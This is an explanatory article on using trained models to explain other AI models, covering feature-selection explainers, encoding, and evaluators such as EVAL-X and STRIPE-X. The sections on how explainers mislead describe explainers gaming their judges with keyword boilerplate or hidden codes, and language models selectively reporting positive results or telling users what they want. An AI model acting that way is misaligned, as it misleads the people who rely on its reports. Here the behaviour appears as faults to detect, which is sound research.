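# Trained search agents as explainers of other AI models, and how to check the explainer

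## What it means for one model to explain another

Explainable AI, also called interpretability research, studies why machine-learning models produce the outputs they do. Most modern models are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic that depend on millions or billions of numerical weights. Training sets these weights automatically, so a person can read every one and still not know why the network rejected a particular loan application. Researchers have developed many methods for explaining such outputs. Some score each part of an input by its importance to the output, and others look for a small change to the input that would have changed the output. A number of these methods use a second model, which researchers either train or simply instruct to investigate the first.

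A model used to explain another model works faster than a person and can try far more inputs. But nobody fully understands the explainer either, and its explanation can be wrong for reasons unrelated to the model being explained.

### Target, explainer and judge

The target is the model that somebody wants to understand. The explainer is the trained model whose output people take as an account of what the target's behaviour depends on. Many explainers are search agents, which generate inputs, edits or experiments and test them on the target. The judge scores these attempts, and can be another model, a fixed rule, a person, or the target itself.

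He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, built a system with all of these parts. Their targets are reward models, which assign numerical scores to a chatbot's answers and so steer the chatbot's training. The explainer is a language model of 4 to 12 billion parameters. It receives a question with two answers, one of which the target scored higher, and lists features of the higher-scoring answer that might account for the gap. The system tests each feature with two edits. Adding the feature to the low-scoring answer should raise that answer's score, and removing it from the high-scoring answer should lower that one's. The target rescores both edited answers. Further training then uses features that pass both tests as examples for the explainer to imitate, and an equal number that fail at least one as examples to avoid.

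Without any such training, the general-purpose language model GPT-4o proposed features that passed both edits only 35 to 38 per cent of the time, depending on the target. Explainers trained on the target's feedback did so 38 to 48 per cent of the time. The test consisted of querying the target, and even the best trained explainer failed it more often than it passed.

### What a decision depends on

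Explanations of this kind are claims about what the target's output depends on. Mothilal and Tan (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, make this precise with a definition from the theory of causation: a feature is a "but-for" cause of an output if changing that feature while holding everything else fixed changes the output.

Their example is a toy model with three inputs, each 0 or 1. The model outputs 1 whenever 0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.1x₃ is at least 0.5. With all three inputs at 1, the sum is 0.6. Setting x₁ to 0 lowers the sum to 0.2 and flips the output, so x₁ is a but-for cause. Setting x₂ to 0 instead lowers the sum only to 0.5, so the output doesn't change. But if x₃ is already 0, the sum starts at 0.5, and setting x₂ to 0 lowers it to 0.4 and flips the output.

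Whether x₂ matters therefore depends on the rest of the input, so a yes-or-no answer is not enough. Mothilal and Tan use two frequencies. Necessity is how often changing only the feature would change the output, among cases where both are present. Sufficiency is how often the output holds when the feature is kept fixed and everything else varies. If every combination of inputs in the toy model counts once, x₁ has a necessity of 1 and a sufficiency of ¾, while x₂ has ½ for both.

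Existing explanation methods tend to capture one of these frequencies and neglect the other, and their answers can differ widely. Mothilal and Tan applied three standard methods to a model that predicts hospital admission from more than 200 patient features. One method ranked triage features highest, another the patient's chief complaint, and the third demographic features. An analyst who used only one of these methods would have had no reason to doubt its ranking.

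### Convincing is not the same as faithful

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what drives the target's output, and plausible to the extent that people find it convincing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) shows how much the two can differ with an imaginary system that highlights the "important" words in a text. When the model's answer is right, the system highlights random content words, and when the answer is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users soon learn to trust the answers that come with sensible-looking highlights, and they do better at their task, even though the highlights don't show how the model reached any answer. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about settings such as criminal courts, where someone may rely on a plausible but unfaithful account of why a model expects a defendant to reoffend.

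They conclude that human ratings of explanations measure only plausibility, because a person who could recognise the model's true reasoning would not need the explanation. This seems right about ratings, but it does not apply to a person who runs an experiment on the model and compares the result with what the explanation implied.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests explanations by asking an observer to predict how a model will respond to a slightly altered question, once with the model's explanation of its original answer and once without. A faithful explanation should improve the predictions. An explanation can pass this test by describing the model's habits correctly even if it is wrong about the model's inner workings. That may not matter to someone who wants to know what the decision was based on, since they want to predict how changes to the question would affect the answer.

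No measure of faithfulness is generally accepted. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the existing tests rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary from one task or model to the next. Jacovi and Goldberg think explanations shouldn't be expected to be perfectly faithful. An explanation is an approximation, so it loses information and must be wrong for some inputs. It is more useful to ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which inputs.

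### Adversarial inputs as explanations

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered, often very slightly, to make a model get it wrong. The idea comes from research on security and reliability, but the search for such inputs closely resembles the search for explanations. A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to an input that would have led to a different decision. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, points out that both come from the same optimisation problem:

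minimise over x′:  d(x, x′) + λ · d′(f(x′), y)

Here x is the original input, x′ the altered one, f the target and y the desired output. The first term keeps the change small, the second pushes the target's output towards y, and λ sets the balance between them.

Freiesleben illustrates this with the example of a woman who is refused a loan by a bank's model. She might learn that the model would have accepted her if she earned €5,000 more a year and had one fewer outstanding loan, which is a counterfactual explanation. Or she might get the loan by declaring two more pets than she owns, which is an adversarial attack. The adversarial attack is arguably more informative to somebody studying the model.

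Researchers disagree about what separates adversarial examples from counterfactuals. Freiesleben holds that an adversarial example must produce a wrong answer, which a counterfactual need not do, and that an adversarial example does not have to be the closest possible alternative. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, regard the two as formally equivalent and say they differ in whether the change means anything to a person.

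An experiment with an image classifier supports the emphasis on meaning. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) made small patches that cause the classifier to label a bee as a fly. They optimised one patch pixel by pixel, but it looked like noise and taught them little. They made another by adjusting the internal values of an image generator, and it showed coloured circles, which suggested that coloured circles push the classifier towards "fly". To test this, they pasted an ordinary picture of a traffic light into a photograph of a bee. The classifier went from 55 per cent confident that the photograph showed a bee to 97 per cent confident that it showed a fly.

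Logicians' definition of a contrastive explanation fits what such a result establishes. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) defines it as a set of features that is enough to change the prediction if their values are free to vary, and from which no feature can be dropped. According to *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023), a contrastive explanation with k features guarantees that there is an adversarial example that alters k features, and the features that an adversarial example alters are enough to change the prediction.

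But one input can have several contrastive explanations, and a search that stops at its first success finds only one. The traffic light was enough on one photograph, but a string of lamps or a bowl of fruit might have worked too. A single success also doesn't show how often the feature matters. Casper and colleagues partly addressed this by optimising their patches over many photographs and positions, so that a patch could not depend on the details of one image. This helps show how often a feature matters, but not how many other features would also work.

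### Why train the explainer

Trying every input is infeasible. A 28-by-28 greyscale image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, so there are 2⁷⁸⁴ ways, or about 10²³⁶, to choose which of them to hide. Shapley values, a popular measure of importance from game theory, average a feature's contribution over such combinations. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and Covert, 2021) notes that calculating them exactly takes a number of model runs that grows exponentially with the number of features. Approximate methods test only a sample of combinations, but they must start again for each new input.

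FastSHAP is an amortized explainer. The researchers train one network on many inputs, and it then estimates the Shapley values for a new input in a single pass, orders of magnitude faster than methods that compute each case separately. The survey *Efficient XAI Techniques* (2023) describes the same strategy for counterfactuals and notes the difficulty of balancing speed against the quality of the explanations. A mistake that the network has learned can also affect every explanation it produces, rather than only one as in a one-off calculation. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a similar warning about language models that write explanations in bulk.

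Researchers can train a search agent by gradient. Over many attempts, an algorithm adjusts the explainer's weights in the direction that raises the judge's score, until the explainer produces successful inputs almost directly. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) trains language models this way to write prompts that bring out a specified behaviour in a target. Researchers can also give instructions and tools to a general language model that has not been trained on the target. The model forms a hypothesis, tests it and uses the result to decide what to try next. Barez and colleagues describe agents that can measure and alter the target's internal activity, and others that only send prompts and compare the outputs. Researchers can also combine the two approaches by first training an investigator and then having it reason its way through several prompts.

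Explainers trained by gradient descent and general language models are likely to go wrong in different ways. Gradient training optimizes an explainer against one judge over thousands of attempts, so if the judge has a weakness, the explainer will probably learn to exploit it. A general language model hasn't been optimized against that judge, but it has tendencies from its earlier training. Barez and colleagues mention selective reporting of positive results and explanations that lean towards what the user seems to want.

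### How an explainer misleads

Any explainer can explain poorly, but three other faults are harder to notice because the explainer may look successful by its own measure.

An explainer model may be trained to do something other than tell the truth. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (2025) discusses language models trained to give explanations that a reward model or a person will score highly. The scorer has access only to the text, so a high score cannot show whether the explanation describes what drove the answer or is a well-written invention.

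The explainer may also find a shortcut, a way to score well without explaining the target. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automated optimiser rewrote a prompt so that every rationale came wrapped in boilerplate full of the judge's preferred keywords. The score rose although the added text had no content. (Explainers that select input features have a subtler shortcut, which Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, call encoding: the choice of features itself passes on the answer.)

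An explainer may have a blind spot, meaning inputs or kinds of behaviour that it does not search or cannot report. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to represent one concept in one collection of text and different concepts in others. A search of only one collection would have produced a neat explanation with no sign that it was incomplete.

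The remedies differ accordingly. A wider range of inputs can expose a blind spot, but it does nothing about a judge that rewards keywords.

### Who checks the checker

A second model brought in to inspect the explanations would have its own objective, possible shortcuts and blind spots, and so would a third brought in to inspect the second. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* shows how easily such a checker can appear sound. Developers tuned a judge on 15 directories of code until it agreed exactly with human labels 80 per cent of the time, but agreement was 51.9 per cent on the full set of 54 repositories.

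A person who inspects the explanations may not do much better. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) reviews attacks that alter an image imperceptibly, drastically changing the explanation but not the model's decision. It also cites tests in which visual inspection favoured methods that people merely found compelling.

The regress of checking explainers stops only at something the explainer cannot influence. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) ask for a check that can refute the explanation and that the explainer's training could not have adapted to. By that standard, the edit tests in *RewardExplainer* are only partly independent. The target's behaviour can refute a proposed feature, but the explainer was trained on those refutations and could have learned to favour features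 that are easy to edit over those that mattered most.

One of several possible ways to check explanations more reliably is to use a target with a known answer. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) cites a line of studies that grade explanations on neurons or other units whose concept the researchers already know. Audits can use planted behaviours, which developers deliberately train into a model, but accidental faults may be harder to find than planted ones.

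Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues propose another option, an independently trained evaluator called EVAL-X, which learns to predict the answer from randomly chosen subsets of features. Because it never trains on the explainer's selections, the two models cannot learn a private code in which the choice of features signals the answer.

People can check a finding if they replicate it themselves instead of rating how good it sounds. For automated pipelines, Barez and colleagues suggest that experts review a random sample of explanations, say 5 per cent, without knowing which ones the automatic checks flagged or approved. Given Jacovi and Goldberg's objection, this review would have to include experiments on the target model as well as careful reading.

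The most direct way to check an explanation is to make the change it names, run the target model again and see whether the output moves as predicted. Šekrst and Geld would give an explanation credit in proportion to how many such predictions come true. But whoever or whatever makes the change may alter something else too. If a language model rewrites an answer to remove its confident tone and also shortens it by a third, either change could have caused a drop in the score.

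## Explainers that pick out input features, and how they learn to pass on the answer

Some trained explainers highlight the parts of an input that mattered most, such as ten words in a film review or a few patches of an X-ray. Nobody can supply the right ten words to train on, so researchers have a second network guess the target model's output from the highlighted words alone. If it guesses well, they infer that the words carry the information the target needed. This inference can be badly wrong if the explainer's choice of words encodes the answer.

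### Training a selector and a predictor together

*Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method of this kind called L2X. A selector network reads the whole input and picks k features, with k set by the user. A predictor network receives those features, with zeros in place of everything else, and estimates the target's output. Training adjusts both networks together to make the estimates as accurate as possible. After training, the selector works on its own as an amortized explainer.

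The justification comes from information theory. L2X looks for the features with the highest mutual information with the target's output, which means that knowing them reduces uncertainty about the output the most. Up to a constant, this mutual information equals the average of log P(y | x_S), where x_S is the values of the selected features and P is the target's output averaged over all inputs that share those values. Nobody can compute P exactly for a typical network, so L2X uses the predictor's estimate instead. For a fixed set of features, a wrong estimate can only lower the score, so a high score should mean that the features are informative.

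Chen and colleagues tested L2X on a target network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The reviews averaged 231 words, and L2X picked ten from each. Given only those ten words, the target returned its original answer over 90 per cent of the time. People who saw only the ten words agreed with the target on 84.4 per cent of reviews, compared with 83.3 per cent for people who read the full text. These checks did not use the predictor, so a code between the explainer and the predictor could not have directly inflated the results. But the target had been trained on whole reviews, so its answers to almost blank ones are hard to interpret.

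Yoon et al. (2019), in *INVASE*, let the number of selected features vary from one input to the next. Their selector gives each feature its own probability of selection, and a penalty discourages long selections. A third network sees the full input and serves mainly to make training less noisy. Jethani and colleagues write the objective behind both methods as:

maximise  E[ log q(y | m(x, s)) − λ · R(s) ]

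The input is x and the answer to predict is y. The selector outputs s, a list with a 1 for each feature it selects and a 0 for each it hides, and m(x, s) is the input with the hidden features masked. The first term is the logarithm of the probability that the predictor q gives to the right answer. It is 0 when that probability is 1 and negative otherwise. R(s) counts the selected features, and λ is the penalty for each one. E is the average over the data and the selector's random choices. If λ is 0.1, a feature that raises the probability of the right answer from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the first term by about 0.59 and adds a penalty of 0.1, so it is worth selecting. L2X has no penalty term and instead sets a hard limit of k selected features.

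L2X takes y from the target model's output, whereas INVASE trains its predictor on the true labels in the data. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) therefore regards the predictor as the model that INVASE explains. Jethani and colleagues also used true labels in their experiments, so their results concern what can be learned about the label from the data, and there is no separate target model. The same mathematics applies to explaining a model. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) note in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* that this only requires replacing the labels in the data with labels drawn from the model.

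### Ninety-six per cent accuracy from one pixel

Jethani and colleagues ran L2X on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and let it select one pixel per image. The predictor identified the digit correctly 96.0 per cent of the time. A network given all 784 pixels was correct 97.8 per cent of the time.

The value of one pixel, often a black one from the background, is not enough to tell ten digits apart. But the selector receives the whole image, so it can classify the digit itself and then select a pixel whose position stands for that digit. The predictor only has to learn which position goes with which digit.

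A toy case shows how little the pixel values matter. Suppose an image has three pixels, each equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2. Its class is the remainder when the sum of the pixels is divided by 3, with a remainder of 0 counting as class 3. Seeing only one or two pixels gives no information about the class, because every remainder is still equally likely, so an honest explanation has to show all three.

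Suppose the selector now picks pixel 1 for images of class 1, pixel 2 for class 2 and pixel 3 for class 3. The image (2, 1, 1) sums to 4, so it belongs to class 1, and the predictor receives a 2 in the first position and two masks. The image (0, 1, 0) is also in class 1, and the predictor receives a 0 in the first position and two masks. It predicts class 1 both times because the visible pixel is in the first position. The predictor is correct for all 27 possible images, and would be just as accurate if someone overwrote the visible pixel with a random value.

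The joint objective gives this code a higher score than the honest explanation. Both give perfect predictions, so the first term is 0 for each, but the honest explanation selects three pixels and scores −3λ, while the code selects one and scores −λ. The selector could raise its score slightly more by showing nothing for class 3.

Jethani and colleagues' Lemma 1 generalises this. If the input fully determines the class, there are at least as many features as classes, and every extra feature is penalised, then a selector and predictor with the best possible joint score use at most one feature per input. With D features, there are D ways to select exactly one, which is enough to give each class its own feature. The predictor can then identify the class from which feature was selected, so its predictions are perfect and a second feature would only add to the penalty.

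An explainer can encode the answer even when labels are uncertain, because different selections can stand for different levels of confidence. There are 307,721 ways to select at most two of 784 pixels, and each could signal a different set of probabilities for the ten digits.

The information-theoretic argument for L2X fails here because it holds only for a fixed set of features, and the selector chooses the set after looking at the input. In training, the predictor therefore receives a given pixel's value only from images where the selector chose that pixel. The digit may be almost certain among those images, even if the pixel's value is uninformative across all images.

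The lemma describes the best possible score, which training may not reach. On MNIST, INVASE seemed to train poorly and selected mostly the same pixels for every digit.

### Features that decide which branch applies

A position code is easy to spot by looking at the highlighted pixels. Jethani and colleagues found another fault that leaves the explanation looking sensible. Some features, which they call control flow features, matter only because they determine which other features matter.

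One example is predicting death among patients who arrive at hospital with chest pain. Troponin is a protein whose level in the blood indicates heart injury. If the level is abnormal, cardiac imaging shows how severe the disease is. If it is normal, the pain may have nothing to do with the heart, and a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector trained jointly with the predictor can use the troponin value to choose which scan to show the predictor, but leave out the value itself. The predictor can then infer from the type of scan whether the troponin level was abnormal. A doctor who reads the explanation sees a relevant scan but no sign that a blood test determined which scan was chosen.

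Lemma 2 states this for any process that works like a decision tree, in which some features determine the branch and each branch uses a distinct set of features to produce the label. The proof compares two selectors. One shows both the branching features and the features that the branch uses, and the other shows only the features that the branch uses. The predictor does equally well with both, because each set of features identifies its branch. The selector that omits the branching features receives a smaller penalty, so it scores higher.

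This may be the more serious fault in practice because it is harder to notice. A single black background pixel is an obviously suspicious explanation for a digit, but a cardiac scan looks like a good reason for a prediction about a heart patient.

### An evaluator that has not seen the selections

If the predictor can learn to infer the label from which features the explainer selects, its accuracy is not evidence for the explanation. Jethani and colleagues therefore score explanations with an independent evaluator called EVAL-X. During its training, a coin flip for each feature determines whether that feature is visible. The flips are independent of the input, so the pattern of masks contains no information about the label, and EVAL-X can at best estimate the probability of each label from the visible values. After training, researchers give EVAL-X the explainer's selections and measure its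 accuracy.

In the three-pixel case, EVAL-X would learn that all three classes are equally likely when only one pixel is visible. Its accuracy on the coded selections would be one in three, while the predictor's was perfect.

An older test, ROAR, also trains a new network, but on inputs that the explainer has masked. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) designed it in *Evaluating Feature Importance Estimates* because a network's behaviour on masked images means little if it never trained on any. The test removes the features that an explainer ranks highest, retrains the network and measures how far accuracy falls. Hooker and colleagues (2019) reported in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that many popular methods ranked features no better than chance on this test.

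Jethani and colleagues discuss a variant that retrains on the selected features and hides the others. The new network trains on the explainer's own selections, so it can learn the code just as the predictor did, and in the three-pixel case it would again be perfect. Hooker and colleagues' original version removes the selected pixel instead. With this particular code, the gap would reveal the class, so accuracy would stay high and the pixel would correctly appear unimportant. However, Puli and colleagues later showed that the original version has trouble with omitted branching features.

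EVAL-X is a single network that has to handle every possible set of visible features. Jethani and colleagues checked it on data with 11 features by training a separate network for each of the 2,048 subsets. EVAL-X gave slightly lower scores than the separate networks, but both ranked the same explainer best. This check is weaker evidence about images. When a coin flip decides whether each of 784 pixels is visible, about 392 are visible and almost never fewer than 300, so EVAL-X is trained on practically no images with one visible pixel. Its low score for L2X on MNIST is surely right in substance, but it depends on a great deal of extrapolation.

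### REAL-X

Jethani and colleagues applied the same idea to training the explainer. Their method, REAL-X, keeps the selector and predictor but trains the predictor only on random masks, like EVAL-X. The selector still learns to raise the predictor's score, with a penalty for each feature it picks, but the predictor never adapts to the selector's choices, so it cannot learn to read a code in them. Other researchers instead trained a second selector against the first to break up the code.

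In the three-pixel case, showing one pixel now scores the logarithm of ⅓, about −1.10, minus the penalty λ. Showing nothing scores −1.10, and showing all three pixels scores −3λ. The selector should therefore show all three if λ is below about 0.37 and nothing if λ is higher. Setting the penalty too high makes the explanation empty but does not turn it into a code for the answer.

Jethani and colleagues compared REAL-X with L2X, INVASE and a control called BASE-X. BASE-X uses REAL-X's optimisation method but trains its predictor jointly with the selector, so comparing the two shows whether any improvement comes from REAL-X's random masks.

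Jethani and colleagues first used three synthetic datasets with 11 features, in which the sign of the eleventh determines which of the others produce the label. REAL-X selected this branching feature for every input in all three datasets. The other methods selected it for 24 to 62 per cent of inputs, depending on the method and dataset. By Lemma 2, these methods should never select it. Jethani and colleagues attributed the exceptions to incomplete training and to L2X's limit k, which can allow it to select an extra feature. REAL-X also found 94 to 98 per cent of all the relevant features, against 76 to 86 per cent for the others. On one dataset, though, 10.7 per cent of its selections were irrelevant features, compared with 1.3 per cent for INVASE.

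EVAL-X's accuracy barely reflected the omissions. On the first dataset, it was 68.6 per cent for REAL-X's selections and 68.5 per cent for BASE-X's, although BASE-X included the branching feature only 35 per cent of the time.

The gaps were much larger on images. Jethani and colleagues used MNIST and 5,600 chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. For each method, they chose the setting that selected the fewest features while keeping the predictor within 5 per cent of the accuracy of a network given the whole image. They also asked two radiologists to rank the four methods' selections on 50 X-rays by whether they gave enough information for a diagnosis. The radiologists saw the selections in random order and could declare ties.

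| Method | MNIST: own predictor | MNIST: EVAL-X | X-rays: own predictor | X-rays: EVAL-X | Radiologists' average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% | 75.0% | 70.3% | 1.08 |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% | 74.3% | 51.7% | 2.29 |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% | 74.3% | 52.3% | 2.85 |
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 3.57 |

L2X was the best method on MNIST and tied for best on the X-rays when judged by its own predictor's accuracy. But EVAL-X was only about as accurate as guessing when given the single pixel L2X selected from each MNIST image. It was also only slightly more accurate than guessing on the X-ray selections of the three jointly trained methods. The differences among those three mean little because the test set had only 300 X-rays.

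REAL-X leads on EVAL-X partly because its selector trained against the same kind of predictor. The radiologists are a more independent check, because they could not have learned a code based on position. They strongly preferred REAL-X, whose selections followed the margins of the heart, and this is good evidence that it did not use such a code. But they judged whether the highlighted regions would help a doctor, and a network may rely on something else.

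### A definition of encoding

Jethani and colleagues described encoding through examples and the behaviour of one family of methods. Puli and colleagues defined encoding for any explainer that selects features, however it works.

Let v be a set of features, x_v their values, and E_v a marker that equals 1 when the explainer selects exactly v and 0 otherwise. An explanation encodes if, for some selections and values that occur with non-zero probability, the label y still depends on E_v after x_v is known. The explainer's choice of features then gives information about the label that their values do not. In the three-pixel case, class 1 has a probability of one third when we know only that pixel 1 has the value 2, and a probability of 1 when we also know that the selector chose pixel 1.

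Puli and colleagues prove that an explainer can encode only if the visible values leave some doubt about whether it would have selected these features, and resolving that doubt changes the prediction. An explainer that always highlights the same features cannot encode, because there is no doubt about its choice. Neither can one that chooses between two features purely at random, because the choice carries no information about the label.

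The definition covers position codes, omitted branching features, and a form of encoding that is easier to miss in text. For example, a review might call the writer's day "terrible" and the film "not great". An explainer could read "not great", conclude that the review is negative, and then highlight "terrible" because that word is a stronger sign of a negative review, even though it isn't about the film.

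Explainers other than trained selectors can also encode. Many language models use attention, which weights some parts of the input more heavily than others, and people often take the most heavily weighted part as an explanation. Puli and colleagues construct a model that predicts as well as possible but whose attention weights hide a branching feature.

If an explanation does not encode, predicting from it is the same as predicting from the visible values. Puli and colleagues call this property "what you see is what you get". An explanation can have this property without being useful, for example if the explainer always highlights the top-left pixel.

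### How EVAL-X can rank explanations wrongly

Puli and colleagues distinguish two standards for a score. A weak detector gives its highest possible score only to explanations that don't encode. A strong detector ranks every explanation that doesn't encode above every one that does. They prove that EVAL-X is a weak detector but not a strong one when it measures the average log-probability of the right label.

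Their counterexample uses three coin flips, a, b and c, each 0 or 1. If c is 1, the label equals a with probability 0.9, and if c is 0, it equals b with probability 0.9. Suppose the explainer may show only one flip, and shows a when c is 1 and b when c is 0. This explainer encodes, because its choice reveals c. EVAL-X receives only the shown flip, so it gives the label that matches that flip a probability of 0.7. The label matches 90 per cent of the time, so the average score is 0.9 × log 0.7 + 0.1 × log 0.3, or about −0.44. An explainer that always shows c doesn't encode, but c alone gives no information about the label, so it scores log 0.5, about −0.69.

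An explainer limited to one flip can score at most −0.44, so someone who used EVAL-X to choose the best short explanation would choose one that encodes. An explainer that showed c as well as the relevant flip would score about −0.33 without encoding. EVAL-X's guarantee applies only when the explainer can show enough to reach the best possible score. People want short explanations, so they usually set a limit too low for this.

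REAL-X has the same weakness. When Puli and colleagues restricted it to one feature on synthetic data, its selections matched this kind of encoding on at least 80 per cent of inputs. They also tested it on images made of four patches, in which the colour of one patch determined whether the label came from an upper or a lower picture of a cat or dog. Limited to one patch, REAL-X omitted the colour patch on every image. This is compatible with its perfect record in Jethani and colleagues' experiments, where it could select any number of features, with a penalty for each. Training on random masks stops a selector from signalling the answer through meaningless pixels, but it doesn't help when the explanation is too short to include the branching feature.

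ROAR isn't even a weak detector. In the coin-flip example, it gives the explanation its top score because removing the flip that the explainer selects leaves nothing that predicts the label. The choice of measure also matters for EVAL-X. Jethani and colleagues reported accuracy and AUROC, which measures how well the predicted probabilities rank the cases. Puli and colleagues found that several encoding explanations, including REAL-X's, matched the best possible explanation on both. This probably explains why EVAL-X's accuracy hardly distinguished REAL-X from BASE-X on the synthetic data.

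Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2024) set out to fool EVAL-X in *Goodhart’s Law Applies to NLP’s Explanation Benchmarks*. They took a model's prediction for a film review and highlighted the words most typical of the predicted class in the training data, using no other information from the model. With ten words per review, EVAL-X reached 83.7 per cent accuracy, compared with the model's 92.5 per cent. This was within the 10 per cent drop they allowed for an explanation to pass as honest. With longer selections, EVAL-X matched the model's accuracy. They also showed that anyone with access to EVAL-X can search a review for a single word that makes EVAL-X give the desired answer.

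A good EVAL-X score shows that the highlighted features are evidence for the label, but not that the target model used them. The typical words do indicate whether a review is positive, so they can score well even if the model based its decision on entirely different words.

### STRIPE-X

Puli and colleagues' own score, STRIPE-X, starts from EVAL-X and subtracts a penalty for encoding:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α · φ

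The quantity φ is the average mutual information between the label and the marker E_v, given the visible values. It is 0 exactly when the explanation does not encode. The weight α sets the size of the penalty, and Puli and colleagues used α = 20 throughout.

An explanation that doesn't encode scores at least as high as predicting from the overall frequency of each label while ignoring the input. For two equally common labels, that minimum is −0.69, so a lower score is a sign of encoding. In the three-pixel case, the minimum is −1.10 and φ is about 0.64, so the code would score around −13.8.

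On the four-patch images, EVAL-X gave −0.41 to an explanation that omitted the colour and −0.61 to one that always showed the bottom-right patch. STRIPE-X reversed the order, with −0.87 and −0.61. Whether this is an improvement depends on what the explanation is for. Nothing is hidden about how the constant explanation's patch is chosen, but half the time that patch shows an irrelevant animal. The explanation without the colour shows the animal that determined the label but leaves out why that animal mattered. A user who knew about the omission might well prefer this explanation, but one who didn't could draw the wrong conclusion from it.

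The guarantee also depends on α. For any pair of explanations, some α is large enough to put them in the right order, but the less an explanation encodes, the larger α must be. With α at 20, a φ of 0.01 subtracts only 0.2 from the score, which could easily go unnoticed. A larger α would magnify any error in φ, which Puli and colleagues estimate with additional trained networks. The EVAL-X part of the score can also be wrong. Puli and colleagues describe a badly trained evaluator that makes confident predictions from pure noise, and an explainer that gets a perfect score by choosing which noise to show it.

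### Explanations written by a language model

Language models can also explain a classification by quoting the words that mattered, without a jointly trained predictor. Puli and colleagues tested Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, on 10,000 artificial film reviews. Each review gave one adjective for the writer's day and another for the film. A closing remark then either left the adjectives as they were or told the reader to swap them, which made it a branching feature. The prompt asked Llama 3 for the sentiment about the film and the words behind its answer. It told the model to choose as few words as possible but include all the words it had looked at.

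When a review called the day "resplendent" and the film "hollow", Llama 3 selected only "hollow" if the adjectives were left as they were, and only "resplendent" if the closing remark reversed them. On more than 70 per cent of the reviews, it selected the adjective that described the film but omitted the remark that determined which adjective applied. The explanations scored −2.78 on STRIPE-X, well below the floor of −0.69.

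That score combines an EVAL-X score of −0.497 with a φ of 0.114, so any α above about 1.7, not just the 20 used, would have put it below the floor. The prompt is part of the problem, because it asks for as few words as possible but also for all the words consulted. These requests conflict, and Llama 3 may have given priority to the first. Puli and colleagues suggest that a wider search over prompts, or training guided by STRIPE-X, might produce explanations that don't encode. Still, people who ask for explanations usually want them short, and a reader of these would have concluded that only the adjectives mattered.

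The experiment suggests a simple check that requires no trained evaluator. A researcher can keep the highlighted words fixed and change something else in the input. If both the selection and the answer change, the explanation has probably left out something important. In this experiment, changing the closing remark would have revealed the omission.

### Amortized explainers since 2025

Newer amortized explainers often drop the jointly trained predictor. *Fast Explanations via Policy Gradient-Optimized Explainer* (Pan, Moniz and Chawla, 2025) describes FEX, which trains the selector by reinforcement learning against the target itself. The selector proposes masks and the target classifies the masked inputs. The reward for each mask is the target's confidence in its original answer divided by the number of features left visible. The target's weights don't change, so it cannot learn a code as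 L2X's predictor did. Compared with traditional methods that work on any model, FEX cut explanation time by over 97 per cent and memory use by 70 per cent.

FEX could still leave out branching features. Its reward strongly favours short selections. A mask that shows ten features and produces a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.09, while one that shows a single feature and produces 0.6 earns 0.6. Puli and colleagues found that REAL-X encodes when its selections are short. The target may also respond oddly to heavily masked inputs, and a selector trained on its responses could learn to exploit this. The training objective contains no penalty for encoding, and Pan and colleagues compare FEX with other methods on computation, the need for training and the access required to the target, but not on resistance to encoding.

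*Learning for Highly Faithful Explainability*, presented at a 2026 conference, trains an explainer in two stages. The explainer first learns from the outputs of older explanation methods, after a filter has removed duplicates and the less faithful outputs. It is then trained directly to improve its scores on a set of faithfulness metrics. The paper proves that one explanation can be optimal on all of these metrics at once, and reports that the explainer beat every earlier method on each metric across image, text and tabular tasks.

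Such a result would rule out encoding only if at least one of the metrics could detect it, and explanations can score well on common faithfulness metrics without being faithful. Hsia and colleagues examined comprehensiveness, which measures how far a model's confidence falls when someone removes the highlighted words. They wrapped a film-review classifier in a program that recognised reviews with missing words and cut the classifier's confidence on them to nearly zero. This raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based explanations from 0.18 to 0.89, although the predictions and highlighted words for ordinary reviews barely changed. With the wrapper, even randomly highlighted words scored higher than the real explanation methods did without it.

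## Setting a second explainer against the first

A code between an explainer and its judge works only while nobody else can send the same signals. Several research groups have therefore trained a second, hostile explainer to mislead the judge. If the judge relies on a code, the hostile explainer can use that code to make it give wrong answers.

### Merlin, Morgana and Arthur

Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, borrowed the idea from interactive proofs, a branch of computer science in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover it cannot trust. Their system has a classifier, Arthur, and two feature selectors, Merlin and Morgana. Merlin picks a few features of an input to lead Arthur to the correct class, while Morgana picks features of the same input to lead Arthur to a wrong class. Arthur receives one selection at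 a time, with no sign of which selector made it, and either names a class or answers "Don't know!".

Training adjusts Arthur to minimise:

(1 − γ) · L_Merlin + γ · L_Morgana

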